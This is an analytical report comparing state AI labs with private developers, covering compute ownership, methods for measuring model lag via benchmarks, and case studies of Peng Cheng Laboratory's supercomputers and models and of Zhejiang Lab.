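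A machine much smaller than the largest company machines can still train a large model. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest single training runs needed. El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's performance, so on paper it had about twice what a frontier training run needed in early 2025. JUPITER has about three times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4. That training run reportedly took 90 to 100 days, so JUPITER could in principle repeat it in about a month.

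In practice it would be harder. Scientists from many fields share public supercomputers, and a month of exclusive use would displace their work. Epoch warns that some clusters lack the fast internal networks that demanding AI work needs, and the figures in the table are theoretical peaks. A developer also has to run many experiments before the final training run, and a machine ten times larger would have more capacity for them. Still, a European state lab would have a large enough computer to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, about three years after OpenAI did.

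### Why the public share fell

Companies are far ahead by these counts, and their lead has grown. This doesn't prove that public ownership caused the gap, because governments may have chosen to spend less.

El Capitan is smaller than Colossus largely because the American government spent much less on it. The government reportedly paid at most about $600 million for El Capitan, while Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion. Public buyers often get large discounts, but even Epoch's estimate for El Capitan, based on chip prices, is only $1.8 billion. The comparison gives no reason to think that the government was bad at building the machine.

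Governments also had other uses for their machines, and the leading public systems of 2019, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, served many branches of science. Companies then found that large models could become products, which attracted investors, whose money paid for more chips. Pilz and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the public share to this cycle.

Governments and universities owned most of the known computing power in 2019, yet companies ran the vast majority of AI training runs over the following years. Owning the hardware was evidently not enough to make a government a leading developer. But few governments had asked their supercomputing centres to take on that role, so these years don't show that governments tried and failed.

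A better test would be a government that set out to train a frontier model, paid for enough chips and then fell short. The European Union's plans come closer to this than most. According to a policy brief from interface, a European think tank, the EU wants to build five "gigafactories" for training and running frontier models, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital costs. Pilz and colleagues' rules would class private projects with that much public money as mixed, so even a successful programme might leave the public share unchanged.

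### Secret government systems

None of these datasets would reliably include a classified project, such as an intelligence agency's model or computer. Epoch adds a model only if reliable documentation shows that it exists, and Pilz and colleagues used public sources to find the computers they counted.

The chip figures can't rule out a large secret machine either. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A hidden copy of Colossus would be about 1% of that, too little to stand out in estimates based on company revenues and analysts' reports. Its buildings and power supply would be harder to hide, since Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, about as much as 250,000 American homes use. An agency that rented its computers from a cloud company would avoid that problem, and Epoch's ownership data would list the chips as the company's.

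## How to measure a state lab's models against private ones

Counts of models and chips measure how much each sector builds, but not how good the models are. Comparing quality requires running a state lab's model and a private one on the same tasks. The choice of tasks can change the estimated gap between them by several months, about as large as the gap between the best Chinese and American companies.

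### Benchmarks and combined indexes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. It gives the most direct comparison available, as long as the same people run both models under the same conditions. It stops being useful once the best models get almost everything right, because a weaker model can then catch up in score while remaining less capable. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, no longer uses many older benchmarks in its main ranking. Its *AI Model Evaluations* lists as "legacy" both MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 graduate-level questions, and the 2025 problems from an American mathematics competition.

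Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks on one scale, so a model's score depends less on any one test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The shared scale also lets Epoch compare two models that nobody has run on the same tests.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks of office work, programming, science and factual recall. Several give the model a computer and a long assignment, which favours models trained as agents. Artificial Analysis labels none of the nine "multilingual", so a public lab that improves its model's performance in a neglected language gets no credit for it. One benchmark has 1,000 hard questions, of which 272 include an image, and this probably lowers the scores of text-only models.

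*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index with 51 points, while Zhipu's GLM-4.7 had 42. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests with harder ones or new editions, so these scores can't be compared with those from version 5.0.1. A state lab that publishes a model but doesn't host it can also disappear from the ranking. Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2* shows no current score for that model, which came out in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, because no provider offers public access to it.

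### Votes, downloads, citations and customers

Some websites show a user two anonymous answers to the same question and ask which is better. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one model is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time. Voters reward answers that are clear, friendly and well laid out. They often can't tell whether a difficult answer is correct, so votes may hide a gap in hard technical work. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* used Elo ratings, other benchmarks and experts' opinions to estimate in 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of seven months since 2023.

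Percentage gaps between models' scores are easy to misread because their size depends on where the scale starts. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Caixin Global's summary of Stanford HAI's 2026 index, puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. On Epoch's index, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. That difference is only about 4%, yet private American models had passed Kimi's score five months earlier.

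Downloads, and the number of new models that outsiders build from a lab's parameters, are better measures of usefulness than of ability. Both counts favour small models that run on one graphics card and have a permissive licence. Automated systems may also download the same file thousands of times. The leading American models aren't open-weight, so they can't appear in these counts.

Citations measure influence on other researchers. They build up slowly, and a paper can become famous for its dataset or method while nobody uses its model. A country can also produce many top papers without leading in models. Caixin Global reports that China produced 41% of top papers but 30 notable models, compared with 50 notable models from the United States.

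Sales are hard to fake because paying customers have a reason to find out which model works, but sales also depend on price, and some state-backed models are free. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* lists K2 Horizon, the newest model from a government-founded university in Abu Dhabi, at $0.00 through a single provider, so its revenue would be zero however good it was.

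### Calculating a lag

A lag expresses a difference in scores as a length of time. If a state lab's model has the score *s*, then

lag = (release date of the state lab's model) − (release date of the first private model to score at least *s*)

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B on 6 September 2023. The model scores 111.1 on Epoch's index. The first private model in Epoch's table to score at least that high is GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Falcon-180B lagged GPT-4 by just under six months.

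That figure is a minimum, because Epoch's table also includes Google's PaLM, from April 2022, without an index score. If PaLM would have reached 111, the lag would be 17 months. The figure also doesn't show the size of GPT-4's lead. GPT-4 scored 126, 15 points above Falcon. In May 2024, the institute released a much smaller model, Falcon 2 11B, which scored 109. Meta's LLaMA-65B, released in February 2023, scored slightly higher, so Falcon 2's lag is about 14 and a half months. But the institute may not have been trying to match the frontier with so small a model, so a fair calculation uses a lab's strongest model.

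The answer can also depend on which test is used. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a private model from April 2026, is a good example because two governments tested it.

| Test of V4-Pro | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks, British government | About equal to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Long simulated attack, British government | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| Five subject areas, US government | Behind the leading American models | About 8 months |

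The American figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, as reported in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The center tested software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning as well as hacking. Both critics and defenders of DeepSeek could accurately cite a row that supports their view.

Another method is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's average annual gain. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points equals about seven months. But Epoch also reports that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed by an average of 8 points and only four months. A trend line smooths out jumps, so a gap that opened during a fast period represents less time than the average rate implies. Any comparison between a state lab and a company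 should use the same method for both.

### Equal size and equal compute

A state lab's models may lag behind private ones because the lab has less skill, less money, or both. Comparing models of the same size, or models trained with the same amount of compute, helps to separate these causes.

The state lab's 7-billion-parameter model, Falcon-7B, scored 93.9 on Epoch's index. Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 95.6, and MPT-7B, from the American start-up MosaicML, scored 93.4. All three came out between February and May 2023, so the state lab was level with private developers at this size.

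Size is a less reliable guide for mixture-of-experts models. Artificial Analysis classes K2 Horizon as large because it has 375 billion parameters, but the model uses only 23 billion at a time. Compute is usually a better basis for comparison, and Epoch's table allows three rough matches between state and private models.

| State model | Compute (operations) | Score | Private model | Compute (operations) | Score |
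|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B, March 2023 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 103.5 | LLaMA-33B, February 2023 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 106.6 |
| Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 111.1 | Claude 2, July 2023 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 119.5 |
| Falcon 2 11B, May 2024 | 3.6 × 10²³ | 109.1 | Gemma 7B, February 2024 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 111.1 |

The state lab trails in every row, by two or three points for the smaller models and by eight for the largest. The error ranges overlap in all three rows, and Epoch calls its compute figure for Claude 2 speculative. Anthropic had also trained Claude 2 as an assistant, unlike the version of Falcon-180B in the table. But Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 113 with about a fifth of Falcon-180B's compute, which suggests that the institute got little from its largest training run. A lack of chips can't explain that result. But this comparison includes only one state lab, so the cause could be its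 choice of training data rather than public ownership.

The release dates have to be close too, because methods improve quickly. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, used slightly less compute than Falcon-180B and scored 133, 22 points higher. Most of that difference probably comes from 15 months of progress across the field.

### A baseline from Chinese companies

The most detailed public study of lag is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It compares test results for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with those for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

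The first part used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. They ranged in difficulty from ones for technically trained beginners to ones for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

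The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack without help. The main exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which the researchers estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The researchers couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. They gave these results less weight because they had fewer exercises of this kind.

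Together, the two parts account for AISI's range of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The researchers didn't tune their setup to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, but only $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A customer could sensibly choose the weaker model to save money, which is another reason not to treat sales as a measure of ability.

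The narrower gap may not last. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later joint test by the British and American institutes supports that caution. They gave models 41 flaws from Chrome's V8 engine and measured how far each got towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks but was far behind the American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

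Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, so their lag behind the American frontier can be subtracted from a state lab's. Suppose a Chinese state lab were 15 months behind. Epoch's average for Chinese models is seven months, so the other eight would be due to public ownership or other features of the lab. But Epoch's figures range from four months to 14, so the remainder could be from one month to 11. Comparing the lab's model with a Chinese company's model from the same month, on the same test, would be much more precise.

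### Leaked tests, chosen tests and borrowed answers

Benchmark questions often end up on the web and then in training data, so a model can repeat answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a state lab's model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions but saw 10% of them, with answers, in training. If it gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, it scores 64%. If the best private models gain two points a month on that benchmark, the leak makes the state model's lag look two months shorter than it is.

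Testers can reduce leakage by keeping their questions secret. Four of the nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index use private data. The Decoder reports that V4-Pro did worse in the American government's private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. Leakage is one possible reason, but DeepSeek may instead have chosen tests or settings that suited its model.

A developer's choice of tests can hide a model's weaknesses, as Kimi K3 shows. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis index, so the claim that it was a strong model was sound. But it did badly against American models on the hardest hacking tasks, which the 35 wins and losses can't reveal. State labs choose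 their comparisons too. MBZUAI and G42 (2025) launched an earlier Abu Dhabi model, K2 Think, claiming that it outperformed models 20 times larger.

Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. It is cheap because the other developer has already paid to produce a model that gives good answers. DeepSeek did this openly when it trained Meta's Llama 70B on outputs from its own R1. If a state lab trained its model on a private model's answers, the comparison at equal compute would leave out most of the cost of producing the state lab's model.

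Distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers, may be weaker on tasks unlike those the answers cover. The Decoder says distillation might explain K3's poor hacking results, though poor results alone can't prove it. Outsiders can best see what a lab borrowed if it publishes its training data and code.

### Current standings

Few state labs have a recent score from an independent tester. The table gives the clearest entries on the two indexes.

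| Lab | Model | Independent standing |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), Abu Dhabi | K2 Horizon, September 2026 | 31 on the Artificial Analysis index; the median for large open-weight models is 18 |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Falcon 2 11B, May 2024 | 109 on Epoch's index; GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, with SenseTime and five universities | InternVL2.5-78B, December 2024 | In Epoch's table, but with no index score |

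Only the first row describes a current model. The Technology Innovation Institute has released newer Falcon models, so its row shows where it stood in 2024. Labs missing from the table, such as Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab, may have scores on other tests.

K2 Horizon scores well above the median for its class, as did its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* gives the predecessor 11 points, against a median of 8 for medium-sized open-weight models. That median is a low bar for a lab that wants to compete with private developers, because half the class scores at or below it and it excludes closed models such as GPT-5.5. K2 Horizon's lag behind private models depends on when one of them first matched its score of 31 on the same version of the index.

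### Labs that evaluate models or supply tools

A lab whose job is to test other developers' models needs different measures, namely how often it finds serious problems that the developer missed and whether it finds them before release. Outsiders could check this by giving the lab a model with planted faults and counting how many it detects, or by seeing whether a second evaluator reaches the same result. The British and American institutes' estimates for V4-Pro are fairly close, which is mildly reassuring about both, although the two used different tests.

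For a lab that supplies models and tools to other researchers, openness matters more than frontier performance. Artificial Analysis scores models from 0 to 100 for openness, and K2 Think V2 tied for first place when it came out, according to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2*. A very open model can still be of little use, so evaluators also need evidence of adoption. Shanghai AI Laboratory reports users in more than 100 countries for its computer vision software, OpenMMLab. A stronger test would be to count the products and papers that depend on the software and assess whether a company would have released something similar anyway. If so, the state lab's tool could be popular and still add little.

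## Peng Cheng Laboratory: state-built supercomputers and the models trained on them

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen helped train two of the largest Chinese language models of 2021. It had its own supercomputer, strong political support and two large companies as partners, so it is a good early test of what a state lab can do when it has the hardware.

### Founding, money and staff

Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set the lab up in March 2018, after President Xi Jinping gave a series of talks on the importance of technology to the region. According to Ding and Xiao, it works mainly with universities in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore. It has the official status of a new research and development institute. Its director, Gao Wen, is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

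The lab's budget is uncertain. An anonymous web page, labindex's *PCL*, puts it at 10–12 billion yuan ($1.4–1.7 billion) a year but cites no source. If that is right, the lab spends roughly three to six times as much as DeepSeek, and a lack of money would probably not explain any weakness in its models. But AI models are only part of its work. In February 2025 it had 129 vacancies in fields including robotics and information security, according to China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push*.

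The lab offers its most senior recruits from abroad 3 million yuan ($410,000) for research and a one-off relocation bonus of 1 million yuan ($140,000). The bonus is about 1% of the yearly package that reportedly drew a DeepSeek researcher to ByteDance. China Brief reports that recruitment drives at Chinese state labs often require people to stay in the country for at least three years. These terms might attract an academic who needs equipment and a research budget, but are unlikely to win over someone with a top industry offer.

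### The whole-of-nation approach

On its website, the lab describes its work as part of a "whole-of-nation" system for developing critical technologies. Under this system, the government picks a goal, brings together the leading companies, universities and labs to pursue it, and pays for shared facilities. The idea has a long history in China, and Xi has revived it to give the state a larger role in fields such as AI.

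Ding and Xiao contrast this newer approach with the older practice of awarding research grants through the National Natural Science Foundation. They think the newer approach may suit large models better, because they are expensive to build and need a lot of computing power.

Supporters also want to stop developers from duplicating each other's work. Chinese companies and labs had produced 79 large models by May 2023. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that this spread computing power too thinly and delayed a model of national importance. He wanted the state to form teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The comparison fits Qian and Xu's finding that centralised economies did better in nuclear technology and aerospace than in computers. A planner can pool chips for a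 known task, but with 79 separate projects, somebody is more likely to find a cheaper method.

MERICS doubts that companies will share resources with their competitors, and sees a tension between state direction and market-led innovation. Peng Cheng Laboratory offers companies time on a large computer as an incentive.

### The Cloud Brain machines

Cloud Brain is the lab's series of AI supercomputers. Huawei and the lab launched the first phase of Cloud Brain II, which used Huawei's Ascend chips, at 100 petaflops, or 100 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second. They planned to reach 1,000 petaflops the following year (SHINE, *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*). labindex lists the machine's current speed as 1,000 petaflops. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual for Ascend chips, the full machine is about as fast as 1,000 Nvidia H100s.

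In November 2023, Gao announced Cloud Brain III, which would use a newer chip, the Ascend 910C, and run at up to 16,000 petaflops. He said it would probably be the largest AI computing platform in the world, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). On the same assumption about arithmetic, 16,000 petaflops is equal to about 16,000 H100s. xAI opened Colossus in 2024 with about 100,000 of them and later expanded it to about 200,000, so Cloud Brain III would not have led for long even if it had been finished the day Gao announced it.

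The machine's present state is unclear. According to labindex, which again gives no source, the lab began expanding it towards 16,000 petaflops in early 2026. If so, the machine was still short of its target more than two years after the announcement.

Export controls may have slowed the project, but they didn't stop others in the same city. On 26 March 2026, Shenzhen switched on a 14,000-petaflop cluster with Chinese chips, networking and software, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*. Three months later LineShine, designed by a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, took first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026). It reached 2,198 petaflops, but in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations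 need, so its speed isn't comparable with Cloud Brain's. These machines are good evidence that China can build very large computers without American chips, and they mean Peng Cheng Laboratory is no longer the obvious place in Shenzhen to find one.

### A power grid for computing

Gao also wants to link computing centres across the country through the China Computing Net, a project the lab leads with Huawei. He expects computing power to become like electricity, which people buy without caring where it comes from. The network would connect AI computing centres, data centres and supercomputers that use different chips, and send each job to wherever there is spare capacity.

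The project is part of a national computing network that China's main planning agency launched in 2021 and wanted in operation by 2025. By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres, and the head of the National Data Administration later warned local governments against disorderly construction. A shared network could put idle centres to use.

Computing is harder to share than electricity because chips that train one model together have to exchange their corrections to its parameters after every step. For a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, those corrections come to about 400 gigabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits a second between two cities would take 32 seconds to send them once, so over a run of 100,000 steps the transfers alone would take 37 days. Developers can reduce the traffic, and MERICS reports that the lab and Baidu introduced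 a method for training models jointly over the cloud. But the network is much better suited to sending whole jobs to a centre with spare chips than to combining distant centres into one large machine.

The evidence from 2026 concerns Chinese computing networks in general. In *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好* (杨, 2026), Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, called them far more complex than people imagine. A scheduler has to consider how far the data is from the chips and what each stage of a job needs. On the same newspaper page, Fang Lei, an industry executive, was more optimistic. Annual rental charges that could once exceed 1 million yuan had fallen to 200,000–300,000 yuan, which made it commercially practical to schedule work across regions. However, Fang thought customers should decide how to combine suppliers, because they care most about the cost. If Fang is right, the state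 should provide fast connections and leave the scheduling to users, which is a smaller role than Gao had in mind.

China also has a second national network meant to pool the country's computers, called the national supercomputing internet. In April 2026, the computer maker Sugon announced a cluster of 60,000 AI processors in Zhengzhou at the core of that network, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). Having two such networks is a sign of the fragmentation that MERICS had warned about. Neither the new cluster nor the lower charges show how much work the China Computing Net itself does.

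### PanGu-α and its missing training

In April 2021, Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and their partners announced PanGu-α, a family of Chinese language models. The largest had 207 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 from the year before. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren et al., 2021) describes how the team trained the largest model on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips.

The model took about 750 gigabytes to store, while a typical AI chip had only 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. The team therefore divided the model's 64 layers into 16 groups and put each group on a different server. Inside each server, eight chips shared the calculations for each layer. This put the chips that exchanged the most data in the same server, where connections are fastest. Sixteen copies of this arrangement worked on different batches of text, for a total of 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 chips. Getting this to work on new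 Chinese chips in 2021 was a considerable engineering achievement.

But the training run was short. Ding and Xiao report that the team stopped after 40 billion tokens. The usual formula gives

*C* ≈ 6 × (2.07 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.0 × 10²² operations

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations and 300 billion tokens. PanGu-α had 18% more parameters but was trained with about a sixth as many operations. Ding and Xiao give a somewhat higher total for PanGu-α of 796 petaflop-days, or 6.9 × 10²² operations. The difference may come from a technique that saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them. This adds about two operations per parameter for each token, which would raise the lower total to 6.6 × 10²².

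The training settings that Zeng and colleagues published don't match the figure of 40 billion tokens. The settings were 130,000 steps with 2,048 passages each and another 130,000 with 1,024, at 1,024 tokens per passage. That comes to about 409 billion tokens, which would be more than GPT-3 was trained on. The settings may be a plan that the team didn't complete, since Ding and Xiao describe a run that ended early. Zeng and colleagues also say their models were still "under-trained" when training stopped.

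DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model later led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. On the lower count, PanGu-α had one token for every five parameters, so its training run was far too short for its size. By this rule, the same 5 × 10²² operations would have been better used to train a model a tenth the size, with about 20 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. Few people knew this in 2021, and GPT-3 itself had fewer than two tokens per parameter. In a comparison by size alone, though, PanGu-α would have come out ahead of GPT-3.

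It is unclear from the published results how good the largest version was. Zeng and colleagues gave benchmark scores only for the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. The smaller one beat CPM, a model of the same size from Tsinghua University and the Beijing academy, on 14 of 16 Chinese tasks when both had a few examples to follow. For the largest version, they reported a perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, of 15.6. The 13-billion version had 17.7, so the gain was modest for 16 times as many parameters. They also estimated that people would accept about 90% of the largest model's poems, summaries, dialogues and stories, but they chose these categories because the model was good at them.

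The early stop is at least as likely to have resulted from competing uses of the machine, or from software that used it inefficiently, as from a shortage of chips. Ding and Xiao treat it as a sign that the team lacked computing power, but at 30% of its planned 1,000 petaflops, Cloud Brain II could have done all of GPT-3's training in about 12 days. Partway through the run, the team also moved half of the 2,048 chips to other experiments.

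### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

The lab's work with Baidu is good evidence that software was part of the problem. ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the 260-billion-parameter model from December 2021, ran on the lab's Ascend chips and on Nvidia V100 chips at Baidu. The Ascend chips were fast at 16-bit arithmetic but slow when calculations were small or varied in size from step to step, which is common in language models. Baidu's engineers fixed the sizes in advance and divided the layers more evenly. With 22% more chips, training became 2.2 times as fast, so each chip did almost 80% more work. They also wrote software to replace faulty machines automatically.

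*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* has 29 authors, of whom 25 worked for Baidu and four, including Gao, worked for the lab. The lab's share was 14%, so under Epoch AI's 30% rule the model would count as Baidu's even if the lab were a university.

This model was also too large for the amount of training it received. Ding and Xiao write that it used about as much computation as GPT-3, based on an estimate of 28 days on 2,048 Nvidia chips, but in the original paper that estimate refers to GPT-3 itself. Their table gives 4.2 × 10²² operations, about 13% of GPT-3's total, which implies training on only 27 billion tokens. Baidu's researchers reported that the model beat the best earlier results on 68 datasets, while noting that it was "insufficiently pre-trained" and still in training. Since a model could evidently set records on the tests of 2021 with a small fraction of GPT-3's computation, these launch results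 are weak evidence that this one was as good as GPT-3.

### Models since 2023

PengCheng Mind is the large model that is most clearly the lab's own. It is open-source and uses MindSpore, Huawei's software for training AI models. labindex also lists a model for robotics and another for scientific research, but gives no test results for either.

A small model from December 2025 has much better documentation. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter model whose name suggests that it belongs to the PengCheng Mind family. Seven of the 12 authors worked only for Tsinghua, three only for the lab, one for both and one for a company. The team published the model's parameters, data and code so that researchers without a company's resources could study the whole training process.

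The team trained the model on the Ascend 910A, which they compare to Nvidia's 2017 V100. The 910A supports only a 16-bit number format with a narrow range. In early experiments, some values inside the model passed 10,000 after a trillion tokens of training, close to the format's upper limit. Software then scaled the numbers down, which rounded many of the smallest corrections to zero and could make training fail. The team had started from the design of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, and they solved the problem by changing parts of it to keep values within range. Engineers with newer chips could have avoided much of this work.

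The table shows the average scores that Luo and colleagues report for models of similar size. The first column of scores covers six tests of Chinese, mathematics and programming, and the second covers nine tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Model | Developer | Chinese, mathematics, programming | Reasoning and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Alibaba | 61.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Alibaba | 50.6 | 68.0 |
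| Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba | 47.2 | 63.7 |
| Kaiyuan-2B | Tsinghua and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 46.1 | 67.7 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Hugging Face | 30.6 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | 29.4 | 69.2 |

Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, released in mid-2024, scores slightly higher in both columns, so Kaiyuan-2B is about 18 months behind for its size. The comparison is a little unfair because Alibaba could use private data and far more computing power. Kaiyuan-2B does well among models with fully public data, beating SmolLM2, from the American company Hugging Face, in both columns. This is a good result for a project meant to help other researchers, but the model is far from the frontier.

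Huawei meanwhile kept making its models larger. In March 2023 it introduced Pangu-Σ, with 1.085 trillion parameters and more than 300 billion training tokens, according to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024). It followed with *Pangu Ultra* (2025), also trained on Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that Pangu Ultra took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 220 times PanGu-α's total using the lower token count for PanGu-α. Kaiyuan-2B was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, as much as Gemma 2 2B, so the formula gives it 2.4 × 10²² operations, half of PanGu-α's total.

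Huawei and the lab worked on the same model in 2021, and both kept using Ascend chips. Four years later, the company was training at more than 400 times the scale of the lab's best-documented recent model. American export controls can't explain most of that difference, although Huawei makes the chips and can presumably supply itself with the newest ones first. The lab may also have larger models with little public documentation. But the record so far fits the prediction that a public lab buys one large computer and then falls behind a company that keeps adding chips.

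### Developer or computing provider

For each of the well-documented models, someone other than the lab supplied much of the engineering.

| Model | Main partners | Software or design from a company | The lab's clearest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peking University | Huawei's MindSpore and its system for managing training jobs | Computer and some researchers |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | Baidu's PaddlePaddle | Ascend chips and four of 29 authors |
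| Kaiyuan-2B | Tsinghua University | Model design adapted from Alibaba's | Three or four of 12 authors |

The lab's own staff still did some of the technical work. Wei Zeng, the first author of PanGu-α, listed the lab as his employer on the ERNIE paper later that year. The names Hengtao Tao and Hui Wang appear on both the PanGu-α and Kaiyuan-2B papers, so the lab has probably kept some experienced engineers since 2021. That is mild evidence against the view that state labs lose all their good people. But a few good engineers aren't enough to run a frontier developer, and none of these projects shows that the lab could have trained a large model without a company or university as a partner.

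Peng Cheng Laboratory is therefore better judged as a provider of computing, and by that standard its early record is fairly strong. It gave Huawei a large machine to train PanGu-α on when most Chinese developers used Nvidia chips. Only three of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's sample were explicitly trained without Nvidia chips. Baidu's engineers then had to make their software work on Huawei's Ascend chips too. This experience may have made it easier for Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips once American controls tightened, though Huawei could have built its own test machine.

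The lab's value as a provider now depends on who gets time on its machines, at what price, and how much of that time goes to work that would not otherwise happen. There is demand for computing power. 杨 reports that Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because the company couldn't buy enough chips. In the first quarter of 2026, Tencent spent 31.9 billion yuan, more than twice labindex's highest estimate of the lab's yearly budget. A public computer on the lab's scale can't relieve a shortage of that size, but it can make a large difference to a university group like the one at Tsinghua.

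## Zhejiang Lab and DeepSeek: a state lab and a private lab in the same city

Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, looks like a good place for a paired comparison, which checks how far results differ between a state lab and a private developer that are alike in most other ways. The provincial government set up Zhejiang Lab, and a hedge fund manager set up DeepSeek. Both are registered in Hangzhou, can recruit from the same leading university, and work under the same national rules and American export controls.

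### Who owns and pays for Zhejiang Lab

The Zhejiang Provincial Government's founding notice, *关于成立之江实验室的通知* (2017), largely settles the disagreement over Alibaba's part in Zhejiang Lab. In it, the province announced its decision to create the lab with funding from the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. The lab would be a "mixed-ownership" institute with a director working under a council. The university and Alibaba would be its two cores, and other universities and companies could join later.

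Alibaba was therefore a founding investor in a provincial project. It also had its own research institute, the DAMO Academy, which may explain some of the confusion. When Zhejiang Lab began hiring in November 2017, the local Qianjiang Evening News's *底气十足的之江实验室首场校招不设人数上限* (2017) explained the difference. The lab ran independently and leaned towards basic research, while DAMO was an internal Alibaba institute that focused more on demand.

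The founding notice doesn't give the three investors' shares, but the public accounts show that the province was still paying years later. The provincial finance department's (浙江省财政厅) *浙江省2023年一般公共预算收支决算表* reports that the province spent 6.24 billion yuan from its own budget on science and technology in 2023, about 1.6 billion less than planned. It attributes the shortfall mainly to a talent programme that paid out according to how many people it actually selected, and to payments for the second phase of Zhejiang Lab's campus, which followed the pace of construction.

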